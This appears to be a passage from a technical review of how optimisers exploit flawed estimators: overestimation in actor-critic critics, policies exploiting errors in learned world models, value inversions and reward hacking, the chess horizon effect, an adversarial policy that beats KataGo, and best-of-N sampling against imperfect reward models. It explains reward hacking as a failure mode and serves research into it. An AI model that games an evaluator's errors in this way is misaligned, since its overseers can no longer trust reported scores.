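| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,434 | 10,307 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,774 | 2,156 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 3,100 | 3,117 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 2,446 | 1,092 | 850 |

Taking the minimum made the return on Ant almost five times as high and also greatly increased it on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the return was slightly higher without it. TD3 is still used as a starting point for new methods, for example in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

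Taking the minimum can make values too low. Fujimoto and colleagues argued that this is much better than making them too high, because the actor avoids underrated actions, so their values stay out of later targets. But an agent that avoids an underrated action may never learn how good that action is.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, built a simple test of this. An agent could go right and receive nothing, or go left to a state with eight actions whose rewards were noisy. When those rewards averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning found the right policy fastest. When they averaged +0.1, ordinary Q-learning was fastest because its overestimates encouraged the agent to go left. Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. So whether a bias helps depends on whether the uncertain options are good, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

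### Using more critics

Lan and colleagues extended Thrun and Schwartz's formula to the minimum of N critics. If all m actions are equally good and the errors are uniform and independent, each update adds an average of

γε(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × m/(m + 1/N)

With one critic, this reduces to the original formula. For the earlier example, with ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, it gives:

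| Critics in the minimum | Bias added by each update | Bias after many updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.81 | +81 |
| 2 | +0.45 | +45 |
| 4 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| 10 | −0.50 | −50 |

Four critics look ideal here only because all ten actions are equally good. If one action is clearly the best, taking the maximum adds no bias, and taking the minimum of four critics lowers the target by 0.59 on average. If that happened at every step, the estimate would fall by 59. Most tasks contain both kinds of state, so no fixed number of critics is right for every state.

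Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, separated the number of critics from the amount of pessimism. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains ten critics but picks two at random for each target:

target = r + γ min[Qᵢ(s′, a′), Qⱼ(s′, a′)]

The full target also includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that the average bias depends on how many critics go into the minimum, not on the total number. The extra critics make the estimates less variable without lowering them further.

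To learn more from each step of real experience, Chen and colleagues had REDQ update its critics 20 times per step, which gives errors more chances to accumulate. When they updated soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that takes the minimum of two critics, equally often, its bias fluctuated and it learned poorly on the two hardest of four simulated robots. REDQ had a small, steady negative bias and learned about as quickly as a leading method that used a world model. Chen and colleagues argued that how even the bias is matters as much as its average size, since an even bias doesn't change the ranking of actions.

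They also tried taking the minimum over every critic in the ensemble. With more than three critics, the estimates became far too low and training became unstable. This weakens the argument that underestimates do not spread. An actor can avoid an action that looks worse than the others, but when the minimum lowers the value of every action, low values enter the targets whichever action it chooses.

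Using ten critics also takes a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a smaller ensemble to reduce it.

### Changing the correction during training

More recent methods vary the amount of optimism as the agent learns. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, start with targets that resemble Q-learning's maximum and end with ordinary actor-critic targets. They reason that the maximum speeds up learning and encourages exploration early on, but that its bias brings little benefit once the policy has nearly settled.

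Omura and colleagues change the penalty on the critic's errors. Ordinary training penalises the squared difference between estimate and target equally in both directions. They multiply the penalty by τ when the estimate is below the target and by 1 − τ when it is above. If τ is 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is equally far above the target, so the critic learns values near the top of the range of targets. As τ falls steadily to 0.5, the estimates return to the average. Across ten simulated movement tasks, this raised TD3's mean score from 493 to 740 and SAC's from 658 to 746. The change affects only the penalty, so the method still uses the minimum of two critics.

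Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, let the algorithm set the level of pessimism itself. The target uses

mean of the critics + κ × average disagreement between them

where a negative κ makes the target conservative and a positive κ makes it optimistic. The algorithm adjusts κ according to whether most targets in a batch are above or below the critics' current estimates. A second setting does the same for the scores that train the actor. In their experiments, the targets soon became conservative, while the actor's scores stayed neutral or somewhat optimistic. The method beat REDQ on most of 14 control tasks.

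However, the figures that guide κ come mostly from the critics themselves, with only one observed reward in each target. If all the critics overrate an action by the same amount, they don't disagree about it, so κ can't correct the error. Taking the minimum of their estimates doesn't correct it either. REDQ's critics are especially likely to share errors because they all learn from the same targets.

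A larger critic can fit the data more closely but may still need as much correction. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the values of ten equally good actions, using exact values at a limited set of states. The more flexible curves passed through every known point but made larger errors between them, and the highest of the ten curves overestimated the true value by more. The experiment did not use regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting such extreme curves, so it doesn't settle whether a large, regularised critic could do without the minimum.

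## How policies exploit errors in a learned world model

A policy can practise inside a world model as often as its designers like without using the real environment, which is especially useful when real practice would require a robot that is slow and can break. But training favours any behaviour that raises the predicted return, so the policy can learn to take advantage of the model's mistakes. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

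### How one wrong prediction can ruin a policy

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a maze. The real route to the goal takes seven steps, but in the world model the agent can pass through a wall and arrive in three.

Suppose the maze has 100 squares, with four possible moves from each. The world model must then learn 400 predictions from a record of real moves. If the record never shows the agent trying to walk through a particular wall, the model may wrongly predict that the agent would pass through it. If the model is right about the other 399 moves, a test on more records of the same kind will probably find no errors.

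Next, the program trains a policy inside the model, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor γ of 0.9. The seven-step route has a return of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and the route through the wall has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. At first the policy moves much as the agent in the record did, so the model predicts its results well. Training then shifts the policy towards the higher return, until every rollout includes the one move the model predicts wrongly. The model is still as accurate on the record as it was before training, but the policy no longer moves like the agent recorded there.

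In the real maze, the agent walks into the wall and stays there. The predicted return was 0.81 and the real return is 0. Comparing the two returns exposes the error, but it requires running the policy in the real environment.

### An agent that won only the simulated game

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the current term to two projects from 2018 and 2019, though the worry is older. In the earlier project, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 counts as solving the game.

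Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model formed by these two networks.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which made the errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

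Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. The network gives a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program draws from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
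| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than a random player in the real game. Exploitation doesn't explain all of this, because at 0.10 the model's monsters never fire, whatever the controller does. The network never switches to the kind of future in which a fireball appears, so every policy survives in the model and the controller has nothing to learn.

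At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller beat the best published average of 820, though its scores varied widely from game to game. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less. The score in the model was highest at 0.10, so choosing a good temperature requires tests in the real game.

Random play was enough to train a model of such a simple game. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly running the current controller in the real environment, adding the results to the training data, and retraining the model. In the maze, the agent's first real collision with the wall would supply the missing data.

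### How far predicted and real returns can differ

The *simulation lemma* bounds how much a policy can exploit a model's errors. If the model's probabilities for the next state are close to the real ones everywhere, then every policy's predicted return is close to its real return. But the largest gap the lemma allows between the two returns grows steeply with the effective horizon.

To state this exactly, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write h for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). For any state and action, take the probabilities that the model and reality give to each possible next state, add up the differences and halve the total. The model's error, δ, is the largest such figure over all states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tightest version of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. For every policy,

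|predicted return − real return| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

When δ is very small, the right-hand side is about h²δ. The model can go wrong on any of roughly h steps, each time with probability δ, and each mistake can affect the reward on about h later steps.

Suppose, as a simple worst case, that an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a ledge. The model predicts that the agent will stay there forever, but at each step the agent actually has a 1% chance of falling to a place with no rewards.

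| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 33.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 |

The same 1% error costs 8% of the predicted return in the first row and 91% in the last.

The lemma isn't useful for the maze because δ measures the model's worst error, not its average error. The model assigns probability 1 to an outcome that never happens for one move, so δ is 1 even though the other 399 predictions are correct. The permitted difference is therefore h − 1, which is almost as large as the largest possible return.

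Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a bound that uses errors that are easier to estimate. They wrote ε_m for the model's average error on states that the old policy visits, and ε_π for the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities. If no reward exceeds r, then

real return ≥ predicted return − [2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)]

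Because of the (1 − γ)² in the first term, the possible loss again grows with the square of the effective horizon. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, r = 1, a model error of 0.01 and no change of policy, the bracket equals 198, although no return can exceed 100.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues therefore limited how far ahead the model has to predict. Their algorithm, MBPO, starts from many different states that the agent has really visited, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps from each, and trains on the results. The robots' tasks last 1,000 steps, but the model never predicts more than a few in a row. A critic estimates the rewards after that, and its estimates have the usual bootstrapping errors.

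If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 14% over 15 steps, 87% over 200 and 99% over 500. In experiments with a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. The policy did worse with 200-step rollouts, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and couldn't learn effectively with 500-step rollouts.

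The world model still reduced the number of real steps needed for training. On Ant, one of the harder simulated robots, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC, the same learning method without a world model, reached in 3 million.

Janner and colleagues also checked for exploitation by running a trained policy for the one-legged robot in both the model and the real environment. The returns were closely correlated. Across all the robots, the model tended to predict returns that were too low, whereas exploitation would make them too high.

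The theory gives less support to short rollouts than the experiments do. When Janner and colleagues adapted their bound to short rollouts, the best length was zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. With that measurement in the bound, the best length can be one step or more if the model is accurate enough.

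MBPO also retrains its model throughout on data from the current policy, as Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, it soon collects data that corrects the error. A program that has to learn from a fixed dataset can't collect new data, so many methods for this setting penalise uncertain predictions instead.

### When a model ranks policies the wrong way round

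As with critics, an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which policy looks best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies. Write M(π) for the return that the model predicts for policy π, and R(π) for its real return. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

M(π) > M(π′) but R(π) < R(π′)

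This reversal is a *value inversion*. In the maze, the model assigns a value of 0.81 to the route through the wall and 0.53 to the seven-step route, but their true values are 0 and 0.53. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, even if training never finds it.

Joar Skalse and colleagues had defined *reward hacking* in the same way in 2022, but in their version the environment stays the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that when the set of available policies is rich enough, an imperfect reward function always produces such inversions unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or rates all policies the same, which makes it useless.

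A set of policies is "rich enough" if it contains some policy and every policy very close to it. For example, if that policy goes left 60% of the time in some state, the set must also include policies that go left 59.9% and 60.1% of the time, and must allow the same small adjustments in every other state.

The same result holds for world models, but it needs a new proof. Skalse and colleagues relied on returns being linear in rewards, so that doubling every reward doubles every return. Returns aren't linear in a world model's probabilities, because changing one probability affects all the steps that follow.

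*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead looks at how returns change with the policy. For any policy, if the small adjustment that raises predicted return fastest points in a different direction from the one that raises real return fastest, then some adjustment raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. The model ranks the policy produced by that adjustment above the policy produced by the opposite adjustment, even though the first has a lower real return.

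The remaining possibility is that the two directions agree throughout a small region of policies. With finitely many states and actions, a return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. The directions must then agree for all policies, which means the model ranks every policy correctly.

If a model makes any ranking error and doesn't rate every policy the same, every rich set of policies contains a pair that it ranks in the wrong order. The almost deterministic policies form one such set, and the policies whose return is close to the best possible form another, so restricting the choice to good policies doesn't remove the problem.

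For almost any finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that some imperfect reward function ties certain policies but never reverses their order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee fails for world models. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible world model ranks correctly, so the failure isn't alarming. Which finite lists are safe in general remains an open question.

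The theorem doesn't show that a given optimiser will find an inversion, or that the inversion will be large. The two policies might differ by a millionth of a point, and according to the paper, small, rare inversions are unlikely to threaten safety. The theorem also needs a rich set of policies. A neural network often has far fewer adjustable numbers than its environment has states, so it can't adjust its behaviour in each state independently, and the set of policies it can represent may not be rich enough.

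### The safe horizon

To rule out large inversions, the same paper introduces a tolerance, ε. An inversion now counts only if the model prefers π by more than ε and reality prefers π′ by more than ε. Adding these two preferences together gives

[M(π) − R(π)] + [R(π′) − M(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket is the difference between a predicted and a real return, which the simulation lemma limits to h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). If that limit is no larger than ε, the inequality can't hold, and there is no inversion of that size. Solving for h gives the longest effective horizon with this guarantee, the *safe horizon*:

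H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a model error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 1, the square root is √400, or 20, so H is (2 + 20)/2, or 11. The discount factor can then be at most 1 − 1/11, or about 0.909. Raising γ to 0.99 with the same tolerance would make the effective horizon about nine times as long, but the model would have to be almost a hundred times as accurate, with an error of about 0.0001.

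The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the agent on the ledge has two actions, one safe and one with a 1% chance of a fall, and the model swaps them. Once the effective horizon exceeds 11, the model's value estimate for the wrong action is higher by more than 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the gap is almost 50, and an optimiser with only these two actions to compare would certainly choose the wrong one.

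The guarantee has limited practical use, because calculating δ requires knowing the real probabilities for every state and action. In the maze, where δ is 1, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2. The tolerance ε also does not cap the agent's loss. If the model rates two policies as equal, the agent may pick the worse one, and the argument above shows only that their real values differ by at most 2ε.

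Shortening the horizon by lowering the discount factor γ also changes the agent's goal. At γ = 0.909, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size, so the agent almost ignores it. MBPO avoids this by shortening only the model's rollouts and leaving γ unchanged.

### Robot policies trained on generated video

In 2026, several groups used video-generating world models to train robot policies. These policies are *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. They usually learn by copying human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them, but it takes more attempts than a physical robot can easily make. In the new methods, the world model predicts the images that would follow each movement, and another network estimates from those images whether the robot has completed its task.

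Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show an example in which a grasp succeeds in the generated video but fails in reality. They call such mismatches hallucinations. Each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next, so small early errors grow, and training then rewards the policy for grasps that would not have worked.

The WoVR method has three countermeasures against errors in the world model. It stabilises the video generator by always including the first real frame in the input and by training the generator on slightly noisy recent frames, so that it handles its own imperfect output better. It starts some rollouts from recorded moments just before a critical step, such as a point where the policy tends to fail, which leaves less time for errors to build up. Partway through training, it also runs the improved policy in the real environment and retrains the video generator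 on the results.

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks in a conventional simulator, which here stands in for the real world. Each policy first learned from one demonstration per task. The other three methods in the table then used 2,500 further attempts in LIBERO for each group of tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains policies on generated video.

| Success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
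|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. WoVR more than doubled the success rate on these tasks but still failed almost two thirds of the time. WoVR's video generator is about four times as large as WMPO's, so the three countermeasures may not account for the whole difference.

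A further experiment isolates the effect of retraining the video generator on the improved policy's attempts. On the Spatial and Object tasks, a generator trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Before this retraining, success in the generated video could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards, the two agreed more closely.

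The gains carried over to physical robots, with 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO.

For longer tasks, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. Each rollout starts from a recorded state at the beginning of a stage and is rewarded for completing that stage, so the video generator never has to predict the whole task. Together with other changes, this raised a robot's success rate at packaging a phone, a four-stage task, from 30% to 75%. The method requires recorded starting states and a separate reward for every stage.

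### Discounting doubtful rollouts or repairing the model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video generator unchanged and reduce the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. A separate network gives each short clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × original reward

where α sets the strength of the penalty. To train the scoring network, Chen and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the video generator and compared the generated clips with what had really happened.

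They tested it on 50 clips that people had labelled. It scored a hallucinated clip higher than a non-hallucinated one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. Chen and colleagues' own version of WoVR, without the retraining step, reached 60.9%. HaWMPO's 2.8-point lead is weak evidence that it is better, because their version of WoVR scored 49.6% on the Object tasks, where Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2% for the original, also without retraining. On a physical robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

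The penalty is also hard to set. With α = 0.3, which worked best on the Spatial and Object tasks, even a success with the highest possible hallucination score keeps 70% of its reward. A real failure gets no reward, so training still pushes the policy towards the hallucinated success. On the Goal tasks, α = 0.3 reached 61.6%, slightly worse than the 64.0% reached with no penalty, while α = 1 reached 66.2%. But a penalty that strong also removes much of the reward for real successes that the generator drew badly.

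In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) discard suspicious successes. Their video generator was not trained on the task, which makes hallucinations more likely. Whenever a rollout appears to succeed, the program replays the same actions in the generator with fresh random noise and drops the rollout if the second video shows a failure. This catches successes that depended on the particular random noise, but it would miss an error that the generator makes every time, like the hole in the maze wall.

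RENEW, the method behind the maze example, repairs the model instead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that people can easily spot physical errors even in tasks they couldn't demonstrate themselves, so a judge sees two short clips and picks the more realistic one. Asking which clip does better at the task could make the model's errors worse, since the agent that walks through the wall reaches the goal sooner.

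If the model gives the events in clips A and B the probabilities p_A and p_B, RENEW takes the chance that a judge prefers A to be

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to the agent passing through the wall and 10% to it stopping there. This implies a 10% chance that a judge would prefer the clip in which the agent stops. When the judge does prefer that clip, training raises the probability of stopping. To avoid wasting the judge's time, RENEW trains three models and mostly has the judge compare clips from situations where their predictions differ.

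With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correct predictions in ten-by-ten mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random comparisons made it worse.

However, each comparison carries little information. To train a model from scratch, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to match the results of training on 1,000 observed moves. The judge was also a program that knew the true rules, whereas human judges would make mistakes. The experiments measured the accuracy of the model's predictions, not the real returns of policies trained in it. In the repaired ten-by-ten mazes, almost 3% of the predictions were still wrong, and one hole in a wall was enough for the agent in the example to exploit the model.

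## What happens when search is pointed at a flawed evaluator

An optimiser can exploit a fixed estimator without any training. For each decision, it can generate many moves, plans or answers and choose the one with the highest estimate. Chess programs have long worked this way, and their programmers ran into the problem decades before anyone trained a world model.

### The horizon effect

A chess program can't usually follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the resulting position with a formula called an evaluation function. The score comes largely from counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop about 3 and a rook about 5. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) coined the term *horizon effect* for the errors caused by stopping the search at an arbitrary point.

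Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, describes a chess position from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Black's pawns have trapped White's bishop, and nothing can save it. The program, playing White, looks three half-moves ahead (White, Black, White), then follows any captures until the position is quiet and counts the pieces.

| White's first move | Rest of the three half-moves | What the program concludes |
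|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop | A black pawn advances and attacks it; White makes any move | Black will capture the bishop |
| Advance a central pawn | Black takes the pawn; White retreats the bishop | White has lost only a pawn |

The second line stops just before the black pawn advances to attack the bishop, and the extra search ignores that advance too because it is not a capture. The program therefore gives up the pawn, and on its next turn finds the bishop in the same danger. It then trades a rook for a bishop, because this again pushes the loss of its own bishop past the end of its search. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves, turning a winning position into a hopeless one.

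The evaluation function overrates positions in which a piece is doomed but not yet under attack, so the search steers towards them.

The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Making two bishop moves first would guarantee the queen, but the benefit lies beyond the program's search depth. The program pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it. White comes out ahead, but by much less than it could have.

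Some early programs searched their preferred line two half-moves further before playing it. This exposes sacrifices that delay a loss by one move, but not those that delay it longer.

Human opponents learned to use the flaw. In 1983, Friedel played a chess computer from a position he would lose even if he captured a trapped knight. He moved his king away instead. The computer then calculated that its winning move would let him take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to postpone the capture. Friedel repeated the trick until the computer had too few pawns left to win.

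### Can looking further ahead make decisions worse?

If the evaluation function is unreliable, looking further ahead gives the program more unreliable scores to combine. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Judea Pearl showed that in some games, searching deeper therefore leads to worse moves. Nau called the effect *pathology*.

In a simple example game, each position offers two moves, and the evaluation function labels positions as won or lost for the player about to move, mislabelling 10% of them at random. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A program that looks one half-move ahead rates a lost position as won if the function mislabels either of those, which happens 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the time. It can also rate won positions as lost, but less often than it would without looking ahead.

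We can see the effect over a longer search by assuming that 61.8% of positions, chosen at random, are won for the player about to move. That percentage then stays the same at every depth.

| Half-moves searched | Chance of misjudging the current position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

Chess programs, by contrast, generally play better when they search deeper. One reason is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead after any sensible move, and Nau found that pathology disappears when neighbouring values are similar enough. Another reason, according to Pearl, is that many bad moves in real games lose quickly, so a deeper search reaches the end of the game in those lines and needs no estimate. Modern programs also have much better search methods. Friedel tried a recent program on a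 position that 1980s programs could throw away because of the horizon effect, and it won easily with a thousandth of a second per move.

### Planning with a learned value at the end

Robots can plan in much the same way, with a world model in place of the rules of chess and a learned value function in place of the piece count. TD-MPC2, a leading method for controlling simulated robots, usually looks three steps ahead and scores each plan as

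r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

The world model predicts the three rewards, and V estimates everything after them. At each step, the planner tries 512 sequences of actions, concentrates on the better ones, and repeats this at least six times. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, and then the planner starts again.

With γ = 0.99, V(s₃) keeps 97% of its weight, so almost all of an error in V passes into the score. Planning still helps because the program relies on V only after three steps rather than after every one. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives worst-case bounds in which a three-step lookahead reduces the harm from a given value error to about a third of what it would be without lookahead.

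But planning can also stop the value function from improving. TD-MPC2 trains a policy network alongside the planner and uses that policy's actions in the value function's bootstrapped targets, while the robot executes the planner's actions. If the value function overestimates the value of an action that the policy favours and the planner avoids, the robot never tries that action, and the overestimate persists as it would with a fixed dataset.

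Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of states that has two endings, one of which the planner overrates. Starting from the left, the planner's lookahead reaches a reward of 10, which it correctly takes, so it never visits the overrated ending. Starting from the right, its lookahead doesn't reach that reward, and the overestimate leads it to the worse ending. An agent without lookahead would have gone to the overrated ending earlier and discovered the mistake.

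TD-MPC2's value estimates were higher than the returns its policy network earned when controlling the robot alone. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 separate controls.

The last figure partly reflects how weak the policy is without the planner. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that the policy alone scored 8 on the humanoid running task, while the full planner scored 136. An estimate can therefore be many times too high for the policy but much closer to what the planner achieves. The overestimate still matters because the targets are supposed to measure the policy's value.

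The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose is to keep the policy close to the planner. Ordinary training adjusts the policy to choose actions with a high Q. Their version instead maximises

Q(s, a) + β log μ(a | s)

along with a small bonus for varied behaviour. Here μ(a | s) is the probability that the planner gave to action a when it collected the data, and β sets how strongly the policy must follow it. The policy then favours actions that the robot has actually tried, so real rewards can correct their values.

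The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on a set of humanoid movement tasks, and greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured them. The average gain was slight on seven dog and humanoid tasks from an older benchmark. Lin and colleagues also trained the policy only to imitate the planner, with no attempt to raise Q, and this worked nearly as well on the two tasks they tested. This suggests that most of the benefit came from no longer optimising the policy against the value function.

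Spieler and Behnke found a less consistent pattern when they repeated the measurement on a running dog. TD-MPC2 overestimated at first, but by less than in the earlier study, and by the end of training its estimates were too low. They concluded that the cause may be more complex than steady overestimation. Their results still support the idea of a mismatch between policy and planner, since the errors were smaller for BMPC, a related method whose policy learns by imitating the planner.

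They also tested a direct safeguard, which lowers a plan's score when several value networks disagree about it. Adding this penalty to an already trained TD-MPC2 reduced its average score in all three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return) | 657 | 652 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| HumanoidBench (return) | 761 | 166 |

The collapse in the last row comes almost entirely from one task, reaching for a point in space, where the return fell from 5,037 to 399. Without that task, the average fell only from about 150 to 133. Although the networks' disagreement worked poorly as a penalty, it was a useful warning sign. In tests of BMPC on the running dog, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns and tended to have larger value errors.

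Searching less is another way to limit exploitation. Dream-MPC, Spieler and Behnke's planner, starts from five plans from the policy and adjusts each one slightly. It queries the world model 15 times per step, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. With BMPC's strong policy, the smaller search did better, raising the average score across all 24 tasks by 20.5%. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it did worse than the full search in all three groups. A wide search therefore helps more when the policy's plans are poor, although Dream-MPC also differs from the larger planner in how it improves its plans.

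### When an opponent finds the flaw

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It improves on the network's initial output by searching through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise only played legal moves. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.

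The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network misjudges these rings so badly that it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate falls only one move before KataGo loses the stones.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Searching ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

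An opponent found this flaw, not KataGo's own search. In Berliner's example, the chess program's own search leads it to give up a pawn, whereas KataGo has to be led into the rings by someone who benefits from them. The result shows that an evaluator can be superhuman in ordinary games and still contain a huge error that the program's own search may not reveal. Since KataGo had to be led into the error, the result doesn't show that search against a learned evaluator usually goes wrong.

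From December 2022, KataGo's developers retrained it to resist the trick by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even at only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, using about half as much computation again, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the trick.

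A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three broader defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks again involved rings of stones.

### Keeping the best of many answers

A language model can search by writing N answers to the same question and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. Gui and colleagues studied this method, called *best-of-N* sampling. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer is good, but also that at least one bad answer gets a very high score.

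Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The scorer gives correct answers 0.99 and nearly all wrong answers 0, but one in a thousand of the model's answers is wrong and scores 1. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains a correct answer and none of the wrong answers that score 1.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
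| 45 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% |

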